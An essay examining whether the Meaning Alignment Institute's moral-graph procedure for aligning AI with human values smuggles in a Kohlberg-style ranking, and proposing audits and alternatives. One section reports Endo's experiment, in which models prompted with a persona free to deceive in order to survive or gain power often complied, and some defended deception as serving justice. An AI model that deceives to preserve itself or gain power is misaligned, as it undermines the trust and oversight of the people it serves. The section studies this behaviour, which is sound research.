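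Mill's rule wouldn't settle the matter by itself. A woman who joins a church at 40 and a woman who leaves one at 40 have each lived both ways, and they will probably give opposite answers. Mill argued that people who know both pleasures and choose the lower have already lost their capacity for the higher one, but someone defending the reverse ranking could make the same argument.

### When disagreement counts as immaturity

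Any ranking of moral growth makes it easy to explain an opponent's view instead of answering it, because the ranking comes with an explanation for why people disagree. Taylor attributes an opponent's error to confusion, unclarity or an unwillingness to face something. Sonnert and Commons cite work by Cheryl Armon, who reinterpreted debates between philosophers as conventional arguments against postconventional ones, which makes one side look less developed whatever its arguments.

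Edelman gives a more appealing version in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, a podcast interview about the 2025 paper. He distinguishes values from tastes by whether you might want a wiser one. Someone who prefers vanilla doesn't want a mentor to lead him to chocolate, but a manager who is new to hiring might be glad to learn what an experienced one looks for. But both managers can check the results of hiring, since bad hires quit or do poor work. A daughter who honors her parents' guidance and one who only weighs it may not agree on what a good result is.

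Some dissenters do have something to learn, so saying so isn't always an evasion. It becomes one when no amount of dissent can change the ranking. In principle, dissent can change a moral graph, because enough "no" votes keep an arrow out and a dissenter can contribute a card that others judge wiser still. But if GPT-4 never writes a story in which someone moves to the dissenter's value, she can no more change the ranking than she could change Kohlberg's ladder.

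### An open ladder

In *Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (2026), Endo openly trains language models toward Kohlberg's stage 6. GPT-4o wrote 50 moral dilemmas in Japanese, and an expert in development checked them. The model being trained answered each dilemma, compared its answer with Kohlberg's stages, and rewrote it around universal principles such as justice and human dignity. Experts checked the rewritten answers, and Endo then trained the model to produce them and to prefer them to its first attempts.

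Two reviewers then scored the models' answers to 20 new dilemmas. Endo also gave the models 40 prompts with a persona that was free to deceive in order to survive or gain power, and counted how often they complied.

| Model | Average stage, before and after | Deceptive answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 4.7 to 6.0 | 62.5% to 12.5% |
| GPT-4o, English | 4.9 to 6.0 | 45% to 22.5% |
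| Qwen3-32B | 4.8 to 5.7 | 22.5% to 37.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.5 to 5.8 | 40% to 50% |

Two Llama 3 models also rose, to 5.6 and 5.8, but still gave deceptive answers to at least 75 percent of the prompts. The larger Qwen model's increase in deception could be due to chance. Endo trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and the other models with a cheaper technique, so the training method may explain why their results differ.

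Still, although every model learned to talk like stage 6, Endo found a clear improvement in behavior only in GPT-4o. Some of the Qwen models' answers defended deception as a means to universal justice. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that higher-stage values will make a model behave better, whether the ladder is explicit or hidden.

Endo answers one objection by stating the target openly, so readers can argue with it. Endo also responds to the charge of Western bias, arguing that justice, dignity and equality appear in many traditions, and acknowledges Gilligan's criticism that Kohlberg's theory neglects care. But people can dismiss dissent as immaturity as easily with an open ladder as with a hidden one. No public chose stage 6 either, and disclosing the criterion lets people object to it but doesn't mean they have consented to it.

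### Consent to a hidden criterion

Consent matters more for a moral graph, because the Institute presents its ranking as the participants' own. If participants used their own judgment to put higher-stage values on top, nobody hid a criterion from them, and the match with Kohlberg's stages would be a finding about how they voted. But if the order came from GPT-4's choice of pairs and stories, participants never saw what determined the ranking, so they can't have agreed to it.

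The participants' approval afterward doesn't fix this, because each of them saw only their own card and two neighboring cards. Someone could accept every such group of three and still object on learning that conscience ranked above scripture, or rights above duty, throughout the graph.

### Ranking values and ranking people

Endo's method ranks people as well as values. Endo argues that the quality of human feedback depends on the moral stage of whoever gives it, and that developers should use only feedback from the highest stage instead of averaging everyone's. This is hard to do in practice because Kohlberg found nobody who reasoned consistently at stage 6. In Endo's experiment, the models wrote the stage 6 answers themselves.

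A moral graph ranks only values. The same person can have a wise value about raising children and a foolish one about money, so one low-ranked card tells you little about its author. But this protects people from being ranked only if the order changes with the context. Suppose two groups hold different values in six contexts, and a coin flip decides whose value ranks lower in each. The chance that a particular group's value ranks lower in all six is 1 in 64. If the graph is a stage ladder and that group tends to reason at a lower stage, its values will rank lower nearly every time.

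If the ranking does resemble a stage ladder, the Institute would have ranked people without meaning to. That is a drawback even if every step on the ladder is a real improvement, because the same people would find their values outranked on every question.

Sonnert and Commons accept a ranking of this kind in politics, where they think a theory of moral development can order ideologies without just reflecting one culture's preferences. But they also argue that many different sets of principles are possible at stage 5, even though people at that stage claim that their principles hold universally. Combining all the sets leads to contradictions, and picking one is arbitrary, so they leave the choice to discussion, which the Institute's participants never had with each other. If Sonnert and Commons are right, even a defender of the ladder shouldn't expect it to show which of two stage 5 values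 is wiser.

### The Institute's later position

In their 2025 paper, Edelman and colleagues propose to fix the form of values and leave their content open, as a grammar determines what counts as a sentence but not what anyone says. One value improves on another if the person who holds it sees it as an improvement, perhaps because it corrects an error or omission.

This position rules out a ladder that designers impose. It also protects dissenters more, because their own point of view determines whether a change is an improvement. But by that standard, the votes in the 2023 trial are only indirect evidence, because the voters were strangers judging a change in an invented person.

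Edelman and colleagues also come closer to Kohlberg than the Institute did before. They describe the rejection of slavery as progress backed by "more general moral principles", although Edelman and Klingefjord had earlier denied that their arrows point toward more general values. For shared norms, they mention the test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. This test resembles reversibility, the only one of Kohlberg's criteria that had no counterpart in the original definition of wisdom. A graph built on these ideas would be more likely to follow Kohlberg's stages, but participants could know why it did.

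On The Jim Rutt Show, the host asked how a format for values could avoid building in the designers' own. Edelman suggested checking that familiar values fit the format and that things that aren't values don't. This is a good test of whether people can express their values, but it can't show that the ranking is neutral. A format could allow both obedience and independence, and the procedure could still rank independence higher every time.

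Replies to *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, the forum post that announced the 2024 paper, were mostly enthusiastic, but one reader raised a related concern, asking whether the Institute had data on how the results change when the process varies in sensible ways. Without such data, it is hard to tell whether the order is one that people recognize or a product of the particular procedure.

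Another comment warned that feedback loops could arise if an AI proposes changes to the graph. If the AI had learned from a graph that slightly favored higher stages, it might propose more changes in that direction, and people used to its advice might approve them more readily. The ladder would look better supported after each round, even though nobody had found a new reason to believe in it.

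## How could such a scheme be audited and redesigned?

To find out how much a moral graph depends on its procedure, you can change one part of the procedure, leave the rest alone and see whether the arrows change. Some of the tests below need only the cards and votes from 2023, and others need new participants.

### Reversing the story

For each pair of cards, GPT-4 would write two stories, one for each direction of change, and the software would show each voter one at random. Half the voters would read about a parent who gives up discipline for curiosity, and half would read the reverse. If 75 percent of the first half but only 25 percent of the second say the parent became wiser, voters prefer curiosity. If 75 percent of each half say the parent became wiser, voters are agreeing with whichever story they read.

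Participants would need the four answer options in the 2023 report, not just "yes", "no" and "not sure". Someone should also check that both stories are equally well written, because a clumsy story could make its value look unpopular.

Psychologists already use this kind of design. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated an earlier experiment on when people think a change reveals someone's true self. Their 803 American participants read about people who had changed, for example in how they treated ethnic minorities. For each moral topic, about half the participants read about a change for the better and the rest read about a change for the worse. On average, participants attributed 2.7 out of 4 improvements and 2.1 out of 4 declines to the person's true self.

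The result for a single topic can be the opposite of the average result. When the story was about a boss, 44 percent attributed the improvement to the true self, while 59 percent attributed the decline to it. An audit should therefore look at individual pairs as well as the overall result.

Two recent experiments suggest how much a model's arguments can move people. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. They randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. It was about equally persuasive in both directions, even though nearly all the theories were false.

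Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, found something similar for moral judgments, with only 53 participants. When a chatbot argued for stricter standards, participants' ratings of an act's immorality rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a nine-point scale. When it argued for leniency, ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both changes were still there two weeks later. But the chatbot nearly always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that further checks ruled out drift as the explanation, but choosing at random whether the chatbot argued for strictness or leniency would have avoided the problem.

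A transition story is only a paragraph, so it could have a much smaller effect than a conversation. Still, these results are a good reason to run the reversed-story test before treating a "yes" as a judgment about the values.

The interview could also influence people. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* lists "leading the witness" among the risks of the Institute's approach. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) offers a way to check for this. Its participants read a dilemma, wrote advice and filled in a questionnaire about their value priorities. Some then discussed a second dilemma with a language model, and everyone later answered a third without AI. Talking with a model temporarily shifted people's priorities toward a more personal focus.

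The Institute could likewise measure people's priorities before the interview, just after it and later, and compare the results with those of people who had no interview. A shift toward personal concerns would matter because the religious branch of the 2023 graph leads to a card about personal growth.

### Scoring the cards

Coders who haven't seen the votes would assign each card a stage and score it for abstraction and breadth. A card is abstract if it is hard to say what a person following it would look at. It is broad if it covers several separate concerns, and broader still if it specifies how to balance them. Different coders should judge stage, abstraction and breadth, since someone who has just placed a card at stage 5 may overrate its breadth.

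If three coders score three features on each of the 85 cards, they will produce 765 scores. At two minutes per score, that is about 25 hours of work, not counting training, so this is one of the least time-consuming tests.

The scores would show whether arrows point toward higher stages only when the higher-stage card is also broader. If arrows point toward more abstract cards even when both cards are equally broad, the Institute is wrong to say that its arrows don't favor general values.

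But features that nearly always rise together are hard to separate. If stage and breadth correlate at .8, an analyst needs about 2.8 times as many votes to measure the effect of either as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. It may be easier to write new pairs in which the higher-stage card is the narrower one than to collect that many votes.

### One value in two wordings

Cards that differ in style usually differ in content too, so scores alone can't show which one voters respond to. An experiment could separate them by expressing the same value in two ways. These invented cards are for the context "when a child refuses to do homework":

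| Concrete wording | Abstract wording |
|---|---|
| Whether he has eaten and had a break before he starts | Whether basic needs are met before effort is asked for |
| Which problems make him push the book away | Where difficulty turns into avoidance |
| Whether I'm helping or just standing over him | Whether my presence offers support or surveillance |

In this context, a parent following either card should notice the same things. The Institute also makes this a condition for merging cards. Independent readers should confirm it before the vote, because an abstract wording can easily cover more than the concrete one.

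Half the voters would then compare the concrete version with a third card, and the others would compare the abstract version with the same third card. If the abstract version wins more often, voters are rewarding the style. The stories should have the same plot in both versions, since a different plot could also affect the votes.

This test is the most direct check on whether people who speak in concrete terms are at a disadvantage. Repeating it with several values would show whether the result depends on how one value happened to be phrased.

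### Separate graphs

An analyst could also build separate graphs for voters with and without a degree, or for each country, and compare the order of the cards the graphs share. Similar orders would suggest that the combined graph doesn't hide a disagreement between the groups. If the orders differ, the analyst can see which arrows change direction.

The comparison needs a baseline, because small samples of voters can produce different graphs by chance even when the groups they come from hold the same views. Suppose 65 percent of people in both groups think B is wiser than A, and 11 people from each group vote. The two majorities will disagree about a quarter of the time. The analyst should also split all the voters into random halves many times and measure how much the two halves' graphs differ. Only a larger difference between the real groups would count as evidence that their views differ.

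Comparing countries takes more care, since each country may produce its own cards. Some cards would have to appear in every country, in translations that local readers have checked.

### One model for the votes

A single equation can combine most of these tests. It gives the chance that a voter judges card B wiser than card A:

logit P(B judged wiser than A) = αd + β(x_B − x_A) + γg(x_B − x_A)

The logit turns a percentage into a number that can be positive or negative. A logit of 0 means 50 percent, 1 means about 73 percent, and −1 means about 27 percent. The other symbols are:

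- d is the direction of the story: +1 if it moves from A to B, and −1 if it moves from B to A.
- x is a card's score on one feature, such as its stage.
- g is the voter's group, for example +1 for people with a degree and −1 for people without one.

α measures how strongly the story's direction affects voters' judgments. If α is zero, reversing the story makes no difference. If α is 0.5 and the cards have the same score, 62 percent of voters will judge B wiser after a story that leads to B, and 38 percent will after a story that leads away from it.

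β measures how much voters favor the feature x, averaged over the two groups. If x is the stage and β is positive, voters tend to favor higher-stage cards whichever direction the story goes.

**γ measures how much the slope differs between the groups.** With the coding above, the slope is β + γ for people with a degree and β − γ for people without one.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.4, γ is 0.3, and B is one stage higher than A. The table shows the percentage of voters who would judge the higher-stage card wiser.

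| Voters | Story moves up a stage | Story moves down a stage |
|---|---|---|
| With a degree | 77% | 55% |
| Without a degree | 65% | 40% |

Most people with a degree prefer the higher-stage card whichever card the story favors, while most people without one prefer the card the story favors. If GPT-4 wrote only stories that favor the higher-stage card, both groups would seem to prefer the higher stage.

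The 2023 data have the same problem wherever a pair had only one story. If B is always the card at the end of the story, d is always +1, and only reversed stories could separate the story's influence from the card's merits.

A positive β for stage doesn't prove bias. If Kohlberg was right about which reasoning is better, people who recognize better reasoning will favor the higher-stage cards. Those cards may also be broader, and the Institute wants people to favor breadth. An analyst can add breadth to the equation and see how much of the stage effect remains. Even then, β applies only to the pairs that GPT-4 selected for comparison.

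The rewording experiment is the exception, because its two versions differ only in how abstract they sound. A positive β there means that voters prefer one way of expressing the same value, which would be hard to defend as a judgment about wisdom.

A nonzero γ shows that groups weigh a feature differently, but not which group is right. Lee and Feldman's results are a reason to expect a nonzero γ for politics. In a second part of their study, participants read about changes in a liberal direction, such as no longer denying global warming, and in a conservative direction, such as becoming religious. They rated on a nine-point scale how much each change came from something deep within the person.

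| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

Each side thought people who moved toward its values were discovering who they had been all along. That judgment is similar to judging whether a new value clarified what was really important about the old one. Voters could therefore understand the Institute's definition and still apply it in line with their politics.

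The equation does not allow for the possibility that the story has a stronger effect on people with less schooling. An analyst can add a term that multiplies g by d to account for this.

### How much the 2023 votes can show

The trial's 1,500 votes average at most about 21 for each of the 71 pairs that had enough votes to consider. If half the voters have a degree, each group has 10 or 11 votes on a pair, and a gap of 40 percentage points could be due to chance.

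An audit would need about 400 votes from each group to detect a 10-point gap on one pair four times out of five. Covering all 71 pairs would take nearly 19,000 people casting three votes each.

Analysts of the 2023 data therefore have to pool the pairs and estimate one γ for all of them. If half of the 1,500 votes compared cards at different stages, and the groups were the same size, the analysts could detect a 10-point gap in how often each group favored the higher stage. In practice, the gap would have to be somewhat larger, because the votes aren't independent.

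Pooling can also hide differences that cancel out. Graduates might favor higher-stage cards about religion and lower-stage cards about parenting, and the overall γ would then be close to zero.

A new trial could use the same number of people more efficiently by testing fewer pairs. With 10 pairs instead of 71, each would get 150 votes, or 75 for each direction of the story. That would be enough to detect a difference between the two directions of about 23 points on a single pair, or about 7 points pooled over all 10.

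In his funding proposal, Klingefjord admitted that a moral graph might have to be larger than expected to improve much on existing methods. If so, he planned to test the idea in a narrower context. A narrow context would also suit an audit, especially a context such as religion or authority, where the suspected ladder should be easy to see.

### What test designers do about unfair questions

Exam designers have a similar problem. A math question about baseball may be harder for a student who has never seen a game than for an equally able student who has. Test designers call this *differential item functioning*, meaning that a question works differently for equally able people from different groups.

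To find such questions, the designers match students from the two groups by overall score and then compare their answers to one question. If the matched students from one group do much better on it than those from the other, the designers look for the reason before deciding whether to drop the question, because the gap may come from something the test is supposed to measure.

An audit of a moral graph could borrow this procedure, but there is no independent measure of wisdom for matching voters. An auditor could instead match them by how often they favor the higher-stage card on other pairs. If graduates and nongraduates with the same record disagree sharply with each other on one pair, the auditor should read those two cards and the story. The story may assume that the parents have a pension, and a more detailed context could state this.

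The 2023 votes are a poor basis for this because someone who voted three times has only two other votes to match on. Twenty votes per person would be much better but make the session far longer.

The method can also miss a graph's general slant toward educated voters. If every pair favors graduates equally, the record used for matching will favor them too, and no single pair will stand out. The rewording experiment can catch such a slant because it compares two versions of the same value instead of two groups of people.

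### If the story decides the vote

If the reversed stories show a large α, the Institute should stop relying on one-sided stories. It has already suggested using real stories from users' conversations instead.

The main drawback is poor coverage. Seventy-one pairs have 142 possible directions, so even if each of 500 people told one usable story, there would be only three or four per direction on average. Some changes would get dozens and others none. Privacy is also a risk, because a story about a suspected pregnancy at college could identify the person who told it. To get stories in both directions, interviewers would also have to ask about changes that people later regretted.

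It would be easier to keep GPT-4's stories and show everyone a story in each direction, though participants would spend twice as long reading or judge half as many pairs. The experiment by Costello and colleagues gives some reason to think this would help. After GPT-4o had persuaded people of a conspiracy theory, another conversation corrected its false claims, and their belief fell to 3.2 points below where it had started. But this also suggests that people may side with whatever they read last, so the order of the stories should be random.

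In another of their studies, the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. The increase in belief dropped to 4.6 points, while arguments against the theories worked about as well as before. The same instruction would do less for a transition story, because a fictional parent's exhaustion is neither true nor false. The Institute could instead restrict each story to what the two cards list. This would take almost no extra work, and it would have kept GPT-4 from adding enjoyment to the case for curiosity.

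The Institute could also ask voters, "What did this person lose by changing?" Its definition requires the new value to fully replace the old one. If many voters say that the astronomy lover lost the ability to finish dull tasks, curiosity hasn't fully replaced discipline, even if most of them called the change wise. The Institute could then hold off on adding the arrow until someone writes a card that covers both values.

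This takes perhaps another minute per story, and someone has to read up to 1,500 answers. A language model could sort them, but it might soften the objections, as GPT-4 did in the Christian participant's interview, so people should check a sample. The extra work would be worthwhile at least for the winning cards, since the Institute intends to train models on them.

### If the wording decides it

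If voters prefer the abstract version of the same value, the cards should stay closer to what participants said. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* already warns that people who are more educated or speak better English might end up with better cards.

Spoken interviews in the participant's own language could reduce this advantage, because many people explain themselves better aloud than in writing. The card could then quote a sentence or two from the interview beside the model's summary, so that voters would see what the participant meant by "respect" or "duty" before judging the value.

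Teng and colleagues used a similar format, in which people spoke to the chatbot and it answered in text. Their study shows that the format is practical, but the participants were mostly young adults recruited through a university, so it provides little evidence about people who left school early.

Speech recognition also makes more mistakes with some accents and dialects, which could create a new disadvantage for the same people. Cards from different countries would still need translating before anyone could compare them. Original quotations also make cards harder to merge, since two people who now share a card might reasonably object to sharing each other's words.

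### If higher stages win anyway

Suppose that reversing the stories makes little difference and voters still favor higher-stage cards when breadth and wording are equal. They may have good reasons, but the word "wiser" may also make them think of educated or high-minded people. The Institute could test this by giving half the voters a different question.

The original plan was for participants to compare their own value with a similar one and say whether it was more comprehensive, without reading a story. A plainer wording could be "If you paid attention to everything on this card, would you still need the other one?" This question is directly about the definition and doesn't prompt voters to imagine a wise person.

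The new wording might make the question harder to answer, because voters would have to think through what each card leaves out. More of them might choose "not sure", and the question could favor people with more schooling. A trial should therefore compare how often people with different levels of schooling can answer it, as well as which card wins. If the new wording removes the preference for higher stages, the old arrows depended on what people associate with wisdom.

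If the preference remains under every wording, the Institute should disclose it. Participants could then see, for example, that conscience tends to rank above law, and say whether they still accept the graph.

### If groups disagree

When γ is large, the Institute could require a majority of each group to agree on an arrow's direction before drawing it. A large group could then no longer outvote a small one, as it does in the example of the two countries and the cards about parents.

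Requiring a majority in every group makes the graph sparser. Suppose 70 percent of people in every group support an arrow. With 21 voters in one pool, a majority will support it about 97 percent of the time. With two groups of 11, both majorities will support it about 85 percent of the time, and with four groups of five, all four will only 49 percent of the time. So the rule needs many more voters, or it will remove arrows that most people in every group support.

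Someone also has to decide which groups to protect. A rule that protects Republicans and Democrats may do nothing for people without a degree, but protecting every possible group would leave hardly any arrows.

The rule can also favor one political side. In Lee and Feldman's study, both liberals and conservatives rated the liberal changes above the middle of the scale, but liberals rated the conservative changes just below it. If those ratings were votes, the rule would probably keep the liberal changes and drop the conservative ones. That may be unfair to the conservative side, because the liberal changes included becoming generous instead of greedy, which people of any politics can approve of. Auditors would have to check the pairs for such imbalances before applying the rule.

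The Institute could also keep several top values in each context instead of one PageRank winner. It could keep every card that voters have compared with others and never judged less wise. If one branch led to "Honoring Parents' Guidance" and another to "Weighing Parents' Advice", a model would have both. This rule would also prevent PageRank from ranking a card above the ones that voters judged wiser.

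But a model would then need some way to choose between the cards. It could ask whether the user's family pools its income, though the user would then have to answer a question or two. If it chose by itself, it would rely on its own unstated preferences, and users would be much less able to check which values shaped an answer. Klingefjord and colleagues already accept "model discretion" for the small share of pairs that their graph leaves unranked. Where a graph contains cycles, they suggest separate personalized models or a vote. Personalized models would accommodate more outlooks, but using them would mean giving up the Institute's aim of one model that people across ideologies and cultures consider wise.

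Direct evidence on any of these changes is scarce. Edelman and colleagues (2025) describe approaches like theirs as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### Voting and bridging instead

A scheme could avoid the word "wiser". In approval voting, people mark every value they would be content for a model to use, and the value with the most marks wins. Participants in the 2023 trial did something close to this when they picked from six cards, but the question was which cards were wise to apply.

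Bridging methods give more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Pol.is and the system that rates Community Notes on X both use the idea. In one simple version, you multiply the approval rates of the different groups:

| Value | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the law | 90% | 30% | 60% | 0.27 |
| Hear both sides | 58% | 58% | 58% | 0.34 |

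If the groups are the same size, "Follow the law" wins the approval vote, but "Hear both sides" wins under bridging. Neither method needs transition stories, a theory of moral learning or a claim that one value improves on another. Both also require less computation. The Institute's procedure used about 35,000 tokens (pieces of text that a language model processes) per participant, or some 17.5 million for the trial, while a pol.is consultation needs no language model.

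Approval counts don't show how values fit together. Suppose honesty and tact each get 80 percent approval. That doesn't settle how a model should answer a user who asks whether a bad poem is ready to send to publishers. A moral graph can include a third card that describes when honesty should give way to tact, with arrows leading to it from the honesty and tact cards. Edelman and colleagues add that if one group ranks free speech above moderation and another does the reverse, a list of preferences makes this look like a difference in taste, because it omits the reasons each group could give the other.

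But the arrows contain fewer reasons than this suggests. A "yes" shows that a voter accepted the move from one value to another, but the explanation for the move comes from GPT-4's story. If voters also said what the person in the story had lost, they would supply some reasons of their own.

Klingefjord and colleagues also object that bridging tends to select vague statements, such as the principle about always doing the right thing. This is a fair criticism of the consultation that produced that principle, but much of the vagueness may come from asking people for short comments. Bridging could also work on values cards. In the Institute's comparison, one group used comments and pol.is while the other used cards and a graph, so we can't tell from the results how much the graph contributed.

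Edelman and Klingefjord consider bridging calculations unnecessary because their graph already contains values that both parties judged wiser than their own. Those judgments depend on the stories, though, so a bridging vote on the same cards would be a useful check. If a card wins in the graph but few people in one group would be content for a model to use it, the arrows leading to it should be re-examined.

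Voting and bridging can still reproduce a stage ladder, because people may approve of an abstract card for sounding educated, no matter how a scheme counts their approvals. An auditor can test for this with the equation for the votes, using approval in place of "wiser" and dropping the term for the story. If β for stage stays just as large, the ladder remains even without the question about wisdom.
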